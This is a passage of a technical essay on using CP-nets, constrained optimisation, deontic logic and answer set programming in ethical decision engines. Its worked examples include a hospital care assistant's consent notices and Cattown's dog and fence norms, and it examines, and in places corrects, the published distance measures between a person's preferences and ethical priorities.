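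A chain of flips can also be extremely long. Boutilier and colleagues construct an acyclic example with a row of three-valued features, some of which have incomplete rankings. The last feature needs two flips to reach its target, and each flip requires a different value of its parent. The parent must then change once more to reach its own target. Each of these three changes takes two flips, because the parent must pass through a middle value. The parent therefore flips 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 times, the feature above it 2 × (6 + 1) = 14 times, and the next one 30 times. The number slightly more than doubles with each feature, through about half the row.

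They also give a hard example with two-valued features in a row, where the growth is much slower. The shortest possible chains compare as follows:

| Features | Two values each | Three values each, some rankings incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 flips | more than 8 |
| 21 | 121 flips | more than 4,000 |
| 41 | 441 flips | more than 4 million |

An engine cannot write out an exponentially long chain quickly, and a person who wanted an explanation would be unlikely to read it. In principle, an engine might still determine that a chain exists without writing it out.

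These results matter less for small ethical examples. With twenty two-valued features, there are about a million outcomes and ten million flips between them, which an ordinary computer can search in seconds. With fifty features, there are about 10^15 outcomes, too many to search in practice. Loreggia and colleagues' concern about an assistant that must quickly choose between two bad options therefore applies mainly to large nets with many connections. Designers can reduce the risk by giving most features a single parent.

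Some uses don't require testing for dominance. An online shop only has to avoid listing a product below one that it dominates, and Boutilier and colleagues show that an engine can produce such a list quickly for any acyclic net. For each pair of outcomes, the engine looks at the features that differ between them but whose ancestors (parents, parents' parents and so on) all have the same values in both. If one outcome is better on every such feature, the other can't dominate it, so the engine may list it first.

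This shortcut is risky for ethical decisions. In the undecided pair from the consent net, consent is the only feature that meets the condition, so the engine lists the named notice above the anonymous one. A nurse would reasonably take the first item as a recommendation, even though the opposite order fits the designers' tables equally well.

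## What does the engine choose when the best outcome is not available?

The best outcome in the consent net is (k, s, d), in which the assistant asks the patient, shares the record and puts the patient's name on the notice. The assistant can't always do this. A law may forbid it, the record system may be down, or a safety rule may keep names off an insecure connection. The engine then has to find the best outcome still available, and a sweep from parents to children may not be enough to find it.

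### Rules that link features

The sweep still works when a restriction only fixes a single feature, such as sharing when the record system is down. The difficulty comes from rules that link features, because an early choice can then block a later one. Suppose the hospital has two such rules:

- If the assistant asks for consent, it may not share the record with the same notice, because patients get a day to change their minds.
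- Every consent request must carry the patient's name, and the request goes to the clinic with the notice.

These rules allow five outcomes. If the assistant asks, its only option is (k, not-s, d), a named notice without the record. If it doesn't ask, it can combine sharing and naming in all four ways, because the hospital forgot to forbid sharing without asking, which the net ranks at the bottom anyway. The outcome (k, not-s, d) dominates three of those four, but not (not-k, not-s, not-d), the anonymous notice. These two outcomes are therefore undominated, and they are the only pair that the net cannot rank.

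A single rule can make the best outcome unavailable and leave more than one undominated alternative. In *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, Alkhiri and Mouhoub describe a diner whose favorite meal is beef, salad and red wine, but the restaurant serves beef only with white wine and chicken only with red. Two undominated meals remain, beef with white wine and chicken with red, both with salad.

### Searching the permitted outcomes

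A *constrained CP-net* is a CP-net with a set of hard constraints. Its solutions are the permitted outcomes that no other permitted outcome dominates. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2003) developed this approach in *Preference-based Constrained Optimization with CP-nets*. *Constraint-based Preferential Optimization* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2005) describes the algorithm, Search-CP. It uses branch and bound to find a first solution, then looks for more, keeping each new candidate only if no solution found so far dominates it.

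In the example, a search that tries preferred values first starts with the outcomes that involve asking. Sharing is then forbidden, so it tries withholding. Anonymity is also forbidden, which leaves the named notice. The search then checks the four outcomes without asking. It keeps the anonymous notice and rejects the other three because the named notice dominates them.

The first permitted outcome found this way is always undominated, because the search visits outcomes in an order consistent with the tables. But finding it can take exponentially many steps, since the constraints may block one combination after another. Each further solution requires dominance tests, which can also be slow. Prestwich and colleagues mention a faster variant by Wilson that uses easier tests, but it is guaranteed to find only some of the solutions, so a nurse might never see the alternative.

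An engine that stops at the first solution has a similar fault. It would send every patient in this situation a named notice, because the search settles consent before naming, and its output would not show that another undominated option existed.

### Turning the tables into hard constraints

Designers can also use an ordinary constraint solver. In 2004, Brafman and Dimopoulos published a translation for two-valued features that turns each row of a table into a hard constraint: if the parents have the values in that row, the feature must take its preferred value. *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues, 2006) presents a version for features with any number of values. An outcome satisfies all these constraints exactly when no change to a single feature would improve it, which means it is undominated.

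The translation also works for nets with cycles. When the assistant chooses between a text and a phone call, and each feature is a parent of the other, the solver finds both undominated outcomes. It reports no solution for the detailed and brief logs, because the preferences there are circular.

Domshlak and colleagues warn against adding the translated rows to the hospital's rules and solving everything together. The translated rows allow only (k, s, d), which the hospital forbids, so the solver would find no solution even though the hospital permits five outcomes. An engine that treated the lack of a solution as a moral dilemma would report one by mistake.

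Prestwich and colleagues get round the problem by applying a row only where the hard constraints allow its preferred value. Applied to the hospital's rules, their method gives:

| Preference | Plain translation | Translation with exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Asking is better | ask | ask, if withholding the record and naming the patient |
| After asking, sharing is better | if asking, share | no constraint, because sharing is forbidden |
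| Without asking, withholding is better | if not asking, withhold | unchanged |
| With a shared record, naming is better | if sharing, name | unchanged |
| Without a record, anonymity is better | if withholding, don't name | if withholding and not asking, don't name |

Only the named notice and the anonymous notice satisfy both the right-hand column and the hospital's rules, so the solver finds the correct pair without any dominance tests.

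In other cases, this method returns outcomes it shouldn't. Suppose the hospital replaces both rules with one: if the assistant asks, it must share. The net's optimum, (k, s, d), is now permitted and dominates everything else. The solver returns it, but also returns the anonymous notice. Asking without sharing is forbidden, and any other single change would make the anonymous notice worse, so the method doesn't detect that asking and sharing together would be an improvement. Prestwich and colleagues suggest looking several changes ahead, which brings the results closer to the true solutions. An ethical engine shouldn't list a dominated outcome beside the best one, so designers should use this fast method only to produce candidates and then test those for dominance.

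### Turning the tables into penalties

Hard constraints can identify the candidates but can't rank them. Domshlak and colleagues therefore also translate acyclic nets into weighted constraints, which make any two outcomes easy to compare. No fast translation can be exact for every net unless P = NP, because comparing two outcomes in an acyclic net is NP-hard in general. Their translation keeps every preference in the net but may add others.

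The engine calculates the weights from the graph. A feature without children has a weight of 1. For any other feature, the engine multiplies each child's weight by the child's number of values and adds up the results. Naming therefore has a weight of 1, sharing 1 × 2 = 2, and consent 2 × 2 = 4. The penalty for breaking a feature's preference table is that feature's weight. The table below compares these weights with two other sets, each listed in the order consent, sharing, naming.

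| Ask? | Share? | Name? | Permitted? | Cost with 4, 2, 1 | Cost with 3, 2, 1 | Cost with 4, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | no | no | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| no | no | no | yes | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| no | yes | no | yes | 7 | 6 | 9 |

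All three sets of weights preserve the net's 27 comparisons. In a chain of two-valued features, this only requires each feature to weigh more than its child. But the sets give different results for the pair that the net does not rank. The named notice wins under the first set with a total of 3 against 4 (lower is better), ties under the second, and loses under the third with 5 against 4.

The result depends on whether breaking the consent table is worse than breaking both the sharing and naming tables. The designers never said, and Boutilier and colleagues note that a CP-net doesn't settle such questions. The doubling rule settles them without anyone's input, because in any chain of two-valued features it makes breaking one table worse than breaking all the tables below it.

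Another weighted method, from Prestwich and colleagues, picks the anonymous notice instead. It gives very large weights to the hard constraints and the translation with exceptions, which both notices satisfy, and a weight of 1 to each row of the plain translation. The named notice breaks two of those rows, and the anonymous notice breaks one. Both methods are reasonable ways to find a good outcome quickly, but neither has an ethical basis for choosing between the two notices.

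Domshlak and colleagues acknowledge that their weights rank pairs of outcomes that the CP-net leaves incomparable. They suggest that a tie might be more reasonable than an arbitrary ranking, since a tie leaves the choice to the user.

The weights also add a scale, which matters if designers combine the net with other soft constraints. Suppose a named notice takes extra staff time, which adds a penalty of 2. Under the weights 4, 2 and 1, its total penalty rises to 5, so it ranks below the anonymous notice, which has a total of 4. The weights 40, 20 and 10 represent the net equally well, but the named notice then ranks above the anonymous one because its total is 32 rather than 40.

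Domshlak and colleagues also propose a version that compares strings of digits. Each string has one digit per table, ordered from parents to children, with 1 for a table kept and 0 for a table broken. This version is meant to preserve every preference in the net, but the published rule for combining strings fails to do so because it keeps only the lowest string. An outcome that breaks the sharing table gets 101 whether or not it also breaks the naming table. The drowning effect therefore recurs after asking and withholding, where naming the patient ties with anonymity although the net ranks anonymity higher. Taking the lowest digit in each position would give the named version 100 and restore the right order.

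### Deciding between the last two

The engine could return both notices to a nurse, with the tables each one breaks. This is the best option when somebody is available to decide and the list is short. But ten unrelated conflicts, each with two incomparable solutions, give 2^10 = 1,024 undominated outcomes.

Weights can help find the pairs of outcomes that need a person's attention. Domshlak and colleagues describe combining two approximations, so that one outcome ranks above another only if neither approximation ranks them the other way. Combining the weights 4, 2, 1 with 4, 3, 2 reproduces the consent net exactly and leaves the two notices unranked. A larger net might need many sets of weights.

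An arbitrary choice is harder to defend. If the engine chooses at random, patients in identical situations can get different treatment. If it always returns the first solution it finds, it treats them alike but follows a priority that nobody approved. Either method may still be better than waiting if nobody is on duty and the clinic urgently needs to know about the missed dose.

The designers can often avoid this by making the missing judgement in advance, as a statement of importance in a TCP-net. A statement that favors the anonymous notice must apply only when the assistant withholds the record. If naming mattered more than consent in every case, sharing a named record without asking would rank above asking and sharing an unnamed one, which contradicts the net.

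A *UCP-net* attaches a utility to each value in each row of a CP-net's tables, and the engine adds up the utilities. Each parent feature's own utilities must differ by enough to outweigh its effect on its children's utilities. Domshlak and colleagues note that generating a UCP-net from a CP-net can take time exponential in the number of features directly connected to any one feature. Designers can avoid that calculation by supplying the utilities themselves, but they then have to justify every number. One statement of importance takes much less work if they only need to settle a single pair. Utilities are more useful when the assistant also has to weigh risks, such as the chance that a missed dose will cause harm.

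## What should the engine prefer once a principle has been broken?

An engine's best outcome may also be unavailable because somebody has already broken a principle. Suppose the care assistant has shared a patient's record without asking. It can no longer ask first, but it can still tell the patient, and presumably should. A duty that arises only when someone breaks another duty is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. Commercial contracts contain many of these. For example, a supplier that delivers late may owe the customer notice, compensation or a penalty payment.

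Logicians often use an example about a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white.

### Why the logic of obligation has trouble

*Standard deontic logic* adds an operator O, "it is obligatory that", to ordinary logic. Two of its principles cause trouble here:

- If p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q).
- If O(p) is true, then O(not-p) is false.

Let f mean "there is a fence" and w mean "there is a white fence". The owner has built a fence.

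1. O(not-f), by the first rule.
2. If f, then O(w), by the second rule.
3. f, because the fence is there.
4. O(w), from lines 2 and 3.
5. w implies f, because a white fence is a fence.
6. O(f), from lines 4 and 5 and the first principle.
7. O(not-f) is false, from line 6 and the second principle. This contradicts line 1.

A logician could instead put the whole second rule inside the operator, as O(if f, then w). This removes the contradiction, but the second rule then adds nothing to line 1, because "there is no fence" logically implies "if there is a fence, it is white". By the same reasoning, line 1 also yields a duty to make any fence green. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, the formal rules in many similar systems either contradict each other or fail some other reasonable test, such as being independent of each other.

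The problem arises because this logic recognises only two kinds of world, perfect and imperfect. Something is obligatory if it holds in every perfect world, and no perfect world contains a fence of any color. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* therefore argues for several grades of world. Having no fence is best, a white fence is second best, and any other fence is worst.

### The color of a fence that isn't there

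A CP-net for the cottage has two yes-or-no features, "fence" and "white", with the first as the parent of the second. No fence is better than a fence, and if there is a fence, white is better. But an ordinary CP-net also needs a row that ranks white against not white when there is no fence. The choice of row affects more than the imaginary paint:

| "White" row when there is no fence | Resulting order |
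|---|---|
| White is better | "No fence, not white" and a white fence are unranked |
| Not white is better | No fence always beats a white fence, but one absent fence also beats another |
| Blank | "No fence, not white" and a white fence are unranked, and so are the two absent fences |
| Both are equally good | No fence, then a white fence, then any other fence |

Only the tie produces the intended order. The first row looks the most natural, but it leaves no chain of worsening flips between "no fence, not white" and a white fence, which differ in both features, so the engine cannot establish that having no fence is better. Ties can make a CP-net inconsistent when another feature's ranking depends on the tied one, but nothing depends on the color here.

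With so few rules, designers could also merge the two features into one with three values: no fence, white fence and other fence.

### Dogs and fences in Cattown

The 2020 paper uses *CP-nets with indifference*, an extension whose tables may contain ties and blank rows. In *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets*, Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues (2022) instead use *generalized CP-nets* (GCP-nets), whose tables may be incomplete or rank the same two values in both orders. Their definition of a GCP-net contains only strict preferences, so they add ties separately. Writing a tie as two opposite strict preferences would make each outcome dominate itself, which they count as an inconsistency.

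Both papers use the same example, in which the mayor of Cattown, a town of cat lovers, enacts five norms:

1. Nobody may keep a dog.
2. Residents are free to keep a cat or not.
3. A house with a dog must have a fence.
4. Any fence must be white.
5. A house without a dog must not have a fence.

Each obligation becomes a row in a preference table that ranks compliance above breach, with arrows from the features in its condition. A *liberty*, which permits both doing something and not doing it, becomes a tie. Having a cat and not having one are therefore tied. No norm mentions bobcats, so they get no table, and outcomes with a bobcat can't be compared with outcomes without one. This separates explicit permission (*strong permission*) from the mere absence of a prohibition (*weak permission*). It doesn't settle whether a resident called John may keep his bobcat, but it shows that his dispute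 with the mayor comes from a gap in the rules.

The five norms leave the color open when there is no fence, so the gap from the cottage returns. Loreggia and colleagues suggest adding a free choice of color in that case. With this addition, and with cats and bobcats set aside, the net gives the following order:

| Position | Dog? | Fence? | Norms broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | none | none |
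| 2 | no | white | 5 |
| 3 or 4 | no | other color | 4, 5 |
| 3 or 4 | yes | white | 1 |
| 5 | yes | other color | 1, 4 |
| 6 | yes | none | 1, 3 |

A resident who won't give up a dog should therefore put up a white fence. Having both is still worse than having the fence without the dog, so the duty to put up a fence doesn't cancel the ban on dogs.

### The match with deontic logic

Both papers prove that these nets correspond to a restricted deontic logic, in which each norm's condition is a list of simple facts and its conclusion is a single fact. A ranking satisfies an obligation if it never places an outcome that breaks the obligation level with or above the otherwise identical outcome that keeps it. The norms define an order made up of the comparisons shared by all rankings that satisfy them, and the theorem states that this order is the same as the net's.

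This needs correcting as printed, because the papers allow rankings to leave outcomes incomparable. A ranking that compares no outcomes therefore satisfies every obligation, so the rankings that satisfy the obligations have no comparisons in common. Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor (2020) avoid the problem in a related logic by requiring every ranking to be complete. With that requirement, a consistent net ranks one outcome above another exactly when every ranking that satisfies the norms does so too.

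The papers also show that a contrary-to-duty set always produces a consistent net if it makes φ obligatory, makes ψ obligatory when φ fails, and forbids ψ when φ holds. In Cattown, φ is having no dog and ψ is having a fence.

The restricted logic cannot directly require one of two things. If dog owners must have either a fence or a leash, Loreggia and colleagues write one norm that requires a leash when there is no fence and another that requires a fence when there is no leash. For a dog owner, having neither is then the only dominated option, as it should be. But each feature is now a parent of the other, so a sweep from parents to children has no starting point. The logic can also state a permission that covers only one side of a choice, but the nets omit such permissions on the assumption that an obligation or a liberty will always imply them.

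The nets also cannot perform *deontic detachment*, which would combine "no dogs" with "if there is no dog, no fence" to conclude that there must be no fence. This limit matters little, because the best outcome has no fence anyway and the conclusion would be wrong for someone who keeps a dog. The 2020 paper describes its results as preliminary, and neither paper tests a working engine.

### Weak constraints

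*Answer set programming* (ASP) is a language in which a programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver returns the *answer sets*, which are consistent sets of statements that fit those facts and rules. A *weak constraint* adds a penalty to any answer set in which its condition holds. Each penalty has a weight and a level, and the solver minimizes the total weight at the highest level before it considers the next.

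*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) encodes duties in this language. A common core lets the solver choose which actions are obligatory, which are forbidden and which the agent takes. Hard rules then reject any answer set in which the agent does something forbidden or omits something obligatory. At level 1, every obligation or prohibition carries a penalty of 1, which keeps the solver from adding needless duties. The norms themselves are at level 2 or above and add a penalty when the relevant duty is missing.

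*Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, 2022), the thesis behind the paper, gives the code for the cottage example, with an extra rule that a cottage by the sea may have a fence. Suppose an inland cottage already has a fence. The solver can't mark the fence as forbidden, because the core doesn't allow forbidden actions to happen, so the first norm adds an unavoidable penalty of 1 at level 2. If the solver also fails to make a white fence obligatory, the level 2 penalty rises to 2. Making a white fence obligatory adds a penalty of only 1 at level 1, so the solver does that.

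Neither norm applies by the sea, so a fence there incurs no penalty and can be any color. An inland white fence still breaks a norm and incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2. The penalties thus separate an exception from a contrary-to-duty obligation.

The printed program has a gap much like the one in the CP-net. It has no rule that a white fence is a fence, so one of the best answer sets for an inland cottage with nothing built yet contains a white fence but no fence. For another paradox, Hatschka includes the corresponding rule that killing gently counts as killing. A similar rule for fences would fix the cottage example.

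The thesis encodes twelve paradoxes. These five show the main techniques:

| Paradox | Difficulty | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ross: mail the letter | In standard deontic logic, a duty to mail it implies a duty to mail it or burn it | The core has no rule for that inference |
| Plato: meet a friend for dinner, or help in an emergency | The agent cannot do both | Helping has a higher level |
| Forrester: do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently | The second duty follows a breach of the first | A cost applies if the agent kills and killing gently is not obligatory |
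| Asparagus: do not eat with your fingers, except for cold asparagus | The rule has an exception | "Unless asparagus is served" becomes part of the constraint |
| Alternative service: fight or do alternative service, but do not fight | One duty offers a choice that another restricts | A cost applies if neither option is obligatory, and another if fighting is not forbidden |

For these cases, the solver returns the duties that common sense suggests, but sometimes only because the programmer encoded the answer in the levels. In the *considerate assassin* paradox, nobody may offer a witness a cigarette, but an assassin who kills the witness must offer one. Hatschka puts the second rule on a higher level and acknowledges that other arrangements are possible.

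Hatschka and colleagues also tested the method on Pac-Man, with norms against eating ghosts. Over 1,000 games, a "vegan" Pac-Man ate about 3 ghosts per 100 games, compared with about 4 under an earlier system based on another deontic logic. In another variant, Pac-Man had to stop for one move after eating a ghost. It ate between 4 and 5 per 100 games, but the published results don't include how often it then stopped. The game is a small artificial test and provides little evidence of how well the method handles duties after a breach.

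Weak constraints also make every pair of outcomes comparable, so they can't leave a question open as the missing bobcat table does. Hatschka and colleagues find some duties cumbersome to encode, such as "see to it that the child stays dry", which may require keeping the child indoors before it rains.

Another approach treats norms as hard constraints. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) encode an obligation as a constraint that removes every world where the obligation is violated, and argue that this resolves the paradoxes. If the actual world must also satisfy the constraint, a program that bans fences has no answer once somebody builds one. The program must therefore either separate the actual world from the worlds that satisfy the norms, or switch off the broken norm.

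### Recording the breach

A ranking can identify the least bad option without recording that anyone did wrong. If a resident of Cattown refuses to give up a dog, the engine returns "dog, white fence" as the best available outcome, in the same form as a blameless one. The color table doesn't show the difference either, because it ranks white above other colors both for a dog owner, who must have a fence, and for someone without a dog, whose fence is already a breach.

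This problem is worse in the ASP encoding. In Forrester's case, the best answer set includes a duty to kill gently and a statement that killing is *not* forbidden, because the core can't represent an agent doing something that remains forbidden. The original duty is reflected only in a penalty of 1 at level 2.

An engine can list the violated constraints beside its choice, as in the last column of the Cattown table. This works if designers name every norm, since a total cost of 1 doesn't identify which norm the agent broke. They also have to mark which rows of a preference table express duties. If they had filled the gap in the cottage's color table with "not white is better", an owner with no fence could appear to have broken a rule about paint.

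Some methods record breaches from the start. Hatschka recounts that Robert Kowalski and Ken Satoh rewrite a duty to do x as "do x or incur a sanction", so every breach leaves a sanction in the answer. Loreggia and colleagues quote the logician David Makinson, who described ranking worlds by the set of explicit rules that each one violates. An engine built that way must list the violated rules before it can rank the worlds, which seems safer than trying to recover breaches from the ranking afterwards.

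A list of breaches still doesn't determine whether the engine should undo a breach or only repair the damage. In the cottage's CP-net, removing a fence is always an improvement, even if the fence is white, so an engine that is free to change the "fence" feature will take the fence down. If the designers enter the fence as a fixed fact, the engine will only paint it. Designers should enter a breached feature as fixed only when the breach can't be reversed, as when the clinic has already read a record.

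## How are one person's preferences reconciled with ethical priorities?

The nets described so far contain only the designers' principles, not the preferences of the person the engine serves. In 2018, Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable proposed letting the person's preferences decide as long as they are close enough to the ethical priorities. Their method measures closeness with a single number, so a harmless disagreement and a dangerous one can get the same score.

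### Two nets and two thresholds

The engine has one CP-net for the person's preferences and another, over the same features, for ethical priorities. Rossi and Mattei describe the procedure:

1. The engine measures the distance between the two nets.
2. If the distance is below a threshold (the *net threshold* from here on), the engine follows the person's preferences.
3. Otherwise, it moves down the person's ordering until it finds an acceptable compromise, which is an outcome within a limit on the distance between decisions (the *decision threshold*).

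In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and is willing to run over certain small animals. The AI system has to determine whether these preferences are close enough to society's.

One approach to reconciling a person's preferences with ethical priorities draws on Amartya Sen's 1974 essay "Choice, Orderings and Morality". The essay suggests that a moral view can rank whole preference orderings, and uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If they acted as though they cared about each other, both would stay silent, and each would be better off even by selfish standards. A moral view could therefore rank the caring ordering above the selfish one.

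Sen proposed ranking preference orderings by how moral they are. Measuring the distance between each person's ordering and an ethical CP-net produces such a ranking, with closer orderings counted as more moral. But Sen's idea doesn't require a single ideal ordering or a count of departures from it.

### Counting disagreements

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, adapt the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. CP-nets leave some pairs unranked, so each pair of outcomes gets one of three scores:

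- 0 if both nets rank the pair the same way, or neither ranks it;
- 1 if the nets rank it in opposite ways;
- p if only one net ranks it, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

The distance is the total score divided by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If p were below 0.5, the distance between two nets could be greater than the sum of their distances to a third, so it would not be a proper distance.

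Suppose the assistant can give reminders by voice or text, in the morning or the evening. The patient prefers voice, and the hospital prefers text because other people could overhear. Both prefer mornings, and neither net has any arrows. With p = 0.5, the scores are:

| Pair | Patient prefers | Hospital prefers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning voice, morning text | voice | text | 1 |
| Evening voice, evening text | voice | text | 1 |
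| Morning voice, evening voice | morning | morning | 0 |
| Morning text, evening text | morning | morning | 0 |
| Morning voice, evening text | morning voice | unranked | 0.5 |
| Evening voice, morning text | unranked | morning text | 0.5 |

The total is 3 and at least one net ranks each of the six pairs, so the distance is 3/6 = 0.5.

The distance also increases when a person has preferences where the ethical net has none. If the hospital had no view on voice or text and left that row blank, the patient's net alone would rank three of the pairs, and neither net would rank the last one. The distance would be 1.5/5 = 0.3, although the patient agrees with every preference the hospital has stated. Designers can't fix this by lowering p, so they should leave matters of pure taste out of both nets before measuring the distance.

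### Two faster estimates

Comparing two nets exactly requires working out how each one ranks every pair of outcomes. For nets with nine features, this took Loreggia and colleagues about 33 seconds per comparison, compared with 27 milliseconds for either of their approximations.

They also argue that no fast method can even test whether the exact distance is 0, unless P = NP. This can't be right for the nets in their paper, which have no cycles or redundant arrows. They show that their fast approximations are true distances, so each equals 0 only when the two nets are the same, and either one would answer the question. Calculating the exact distance in general may still be hard, as they conjecture elsewhere. The conjecture is plausible because it can be hard to determine whether a CP-net ranks a given pair of outcomes at all.

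The approximation called *O-CPD* works when one order of the features puts parents before children in both nets. It uses that order to turn each net's partial ordering into a complete ranking, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second, and so on. It then counts the pairs that the two rankings reverse. A program can get the same result directly from the tables. With m two-valued features,

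O-CPD = Σ 2^f(X) × r(X) / (2^m − 1),

where the sum runs over the features, f(X) is the number of features after X in the order, and r(X) is the share of rows in X's table on which the nets disagree. Before comparing the tables, the program expands them so that X has the same parents in both nets.

For the two reminder nets, O-CPD is 4/6 (about 0.67) if the choice of voice or text comes first and 2/6 (about 0.33) if the time of day comes first. Both orders are allowed because the features are independent. With a net threshold of 0.5, the engine would override the patient under one order and follow the patient under the other.

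The other approximation, *I-CPD*, doesn't need a shared order. It adds 2^(m − 1 − parents + children) for each row on which the nets disagree, then divides the total by the largest possible total. Here "parents" is the number of features that the row's feature directly depends on, and "children" is the number that directly depend on it. For the reminder nets, I-CPD gives the exact answer, 0.5.

The published formula for the largest total mistakenly counts only one row for each feature, when it should count every row. As a result, if two nets with any arrows disagreed on every row, their distance would come out above 1.

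### Accuracy on random nets

Because they lacked real-world data, Loreggia and colleagues tested both approximations on randomly generated CP-nets, 1,000 for each size from two to nine features. They report that the average error never exceeds 10%. For nets without a shared order of features, I-CPD's error settles at about 7%. They also used each approximation to judge which of two nets was closer to a third. O-CPD was wrong about 9% of the time and I-CPD about 13%, and both did better than two standard ways of comparing lists of numbers.

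The published formula for average error lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the average can be small even when individual errors are large. In the reminder example, O-CPD is a third too high under one order and a third too low under the other, so the average error is zero.

A follow-up, *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), measures absolute errors, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. On a scale from 0 to 1, I-CPD is off by an average of 0.058 with three features and 0.037 with seven. These errors are fairly small, but they were measured on random nets, which are unlikely to resemble the ones people write. A random choice among all possible nets tends to produce dense ones, because a two-valued feature has only two possible tables if it has no parents but up to 65,536 if it has four. A hospital's net would probably have few arrows and many more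 unranked pairs, and the approximations go wrong on those pairs.

### Estimating the distance with a neural network

CPMetric is a neural network that estimates the distance between two CP-nets. It converts each net's arrows and tables into a short list of numbers, then uses the two lists to predict the distance. For each size from three to seven features, Loreggia and colleagues generated 1,000 random nets and used 900 for training and 100 for testing. They repeated this with ten different splits. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* also describes a separate test with 1,000 random triples of nets per size, in which the task was to identify which of two nets was closer to a third.

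The results below are for the version whose encoding stage they trained beforehand on the arrows and tables together.

| Features | Mean error, I-CPD | Mean error, CPMetric | Closer net identified, I-CPD | Closer net identified, CPMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.042 | 91.8% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 90.1% | 86.8% |
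| 7 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 89.9% | 85.1% |

CPMetric estimates the distance more accurately but is worse at identifying the closer net. It therefore seems the better choice for applying the net threshold, which requires an accurate distance. But the random nets in the experiment were mostly a moderate distance apart, and Loreggia and colleagues note that training examples with distances near 0 and 1 are hard to get. A sensible net threshold would probably be fairly low, in a range where CPMetric was trained on few examples.

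Speed is a weak reason to use CPMetric. With seven features, CPMetric took about 0.14 milliseconds per comparison and I-CPD took 4.65, a difference no patient would notice. CPMetric may also scale badly, because its input uses m × 2^(m−1) cells to represent the tables for m features. That is 448 cells for seven features but more than ten million for twenty. Its training examples also need exact distances, which take exponential time to calculate.

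CPMetric also fits awkwardly with a design that Rossi and Loreggia consider, which is modeled on fast and slow thinking in people. In that design, a learned system would handle preferences and a slower, logical one would handle ethics. With CPMetric, the learned system would decide whether the ethical priorities apply at all.

### Moving down the person's ordering

If the nets are too far apart, the engine searches for a compromise. For example, a patient may prefer not to be asked, not to have the record shared and not to be named, whatever else the assistant does. The ethical net is the original consent net, whose best outcome is to ask, share the record and name the patient. The exact distance between the two nets is 18/28, or about 0.64, so with a net threshold of 0.3 the engine would move down the patient's ordering.

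The patient's net leaves many outcomes unranked, so the engine needs a way to put them in a line. The table uses the dictionary method with consent first:

| Patient's order | Ask? | Share? | Name? | Position in ethical order | Features that differ from ethical best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 4 or 5 | 3 |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 7 | 1 |
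| 5 | yes | no | no | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | 4 or 5 | 1 |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |

Rossi and Mattei don't specify how to measure the distance between two decisions. An obvious measure is the number of features that differ, which Alkhiri and Mouhoub use as part of their similarity score for constrained CP-nets. This measure works badly here because an engine that accepts outcomes differing from the ethical best in at most two features stops at the second row and sends a named notice without asking. The patient likes this less than the anonymous notice in the first row, and it also ranks lower in the ethical net.

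A stricter limit, which accepts a difference of only one feature, gives an even worse result. The engine stops at the fourth row and shares a named record without asking, which ranks seventh of eight in the ethical order. This outcome matches the ethically best outcome on sharing and naming, but those choices are right only if the patient has agreed.

Measuring the decision by its position in the ethical order would be better. If the engine accepts only the top three positions, it stops at the fifth row, where the assistant asks for consent but withholds the record and doesn't name the patient. The patient puts up with one question but keeps their privacy. This measure needs a rule for unranked pairs and may be slow to calculate for a large net.

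The net threshold looks unnecessary once a good decision threshold is in place. If the person's favorite outcome meets the decision threshold, the engine returns it whether or not the nets are close. If it doesn't, the engine returns it only when the nets are close. So the net threshold only lets through favorites that the decision threshold would have rejected.

A person's mostly sound values are a poor reason to carry out a particular request that fails the ethical test. They may be a good reason to trust the person in general, and one could argue that they earn the person some leeway, which fits Sen's idea of judging whole orderings.

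### What the person gives up

*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) is a single page in the conference proceedings. In a separate abstract under the same title, Loreggia reports an experiment in which decision quality, judged by the person's own preferences, "does not significantly degrade" when the decisions conform to the ethical principles. The abstract has no figures and doesn't describe the measure of quality, the thresholds or the cases tested.

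Without these details, the result is weak evidence for the method. A very permissive CP-net threshold would almost never override anyone, so people would lose almost nothing and the decisions would be hardly more ethical. A useful test would report both the person's loss and the ethical gain at a range of thresholds.

How much the patient seems to lose in a compromise also depends on the measure of quality. In the example above, the sensible compromise differs from the patient's favorite outcome only in that the assistant asks a question, yet it ranks fifth of eight in the patient's order. It would rank second if the dictionary method put consent last instead of first.

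### Grave and trivial disagreements

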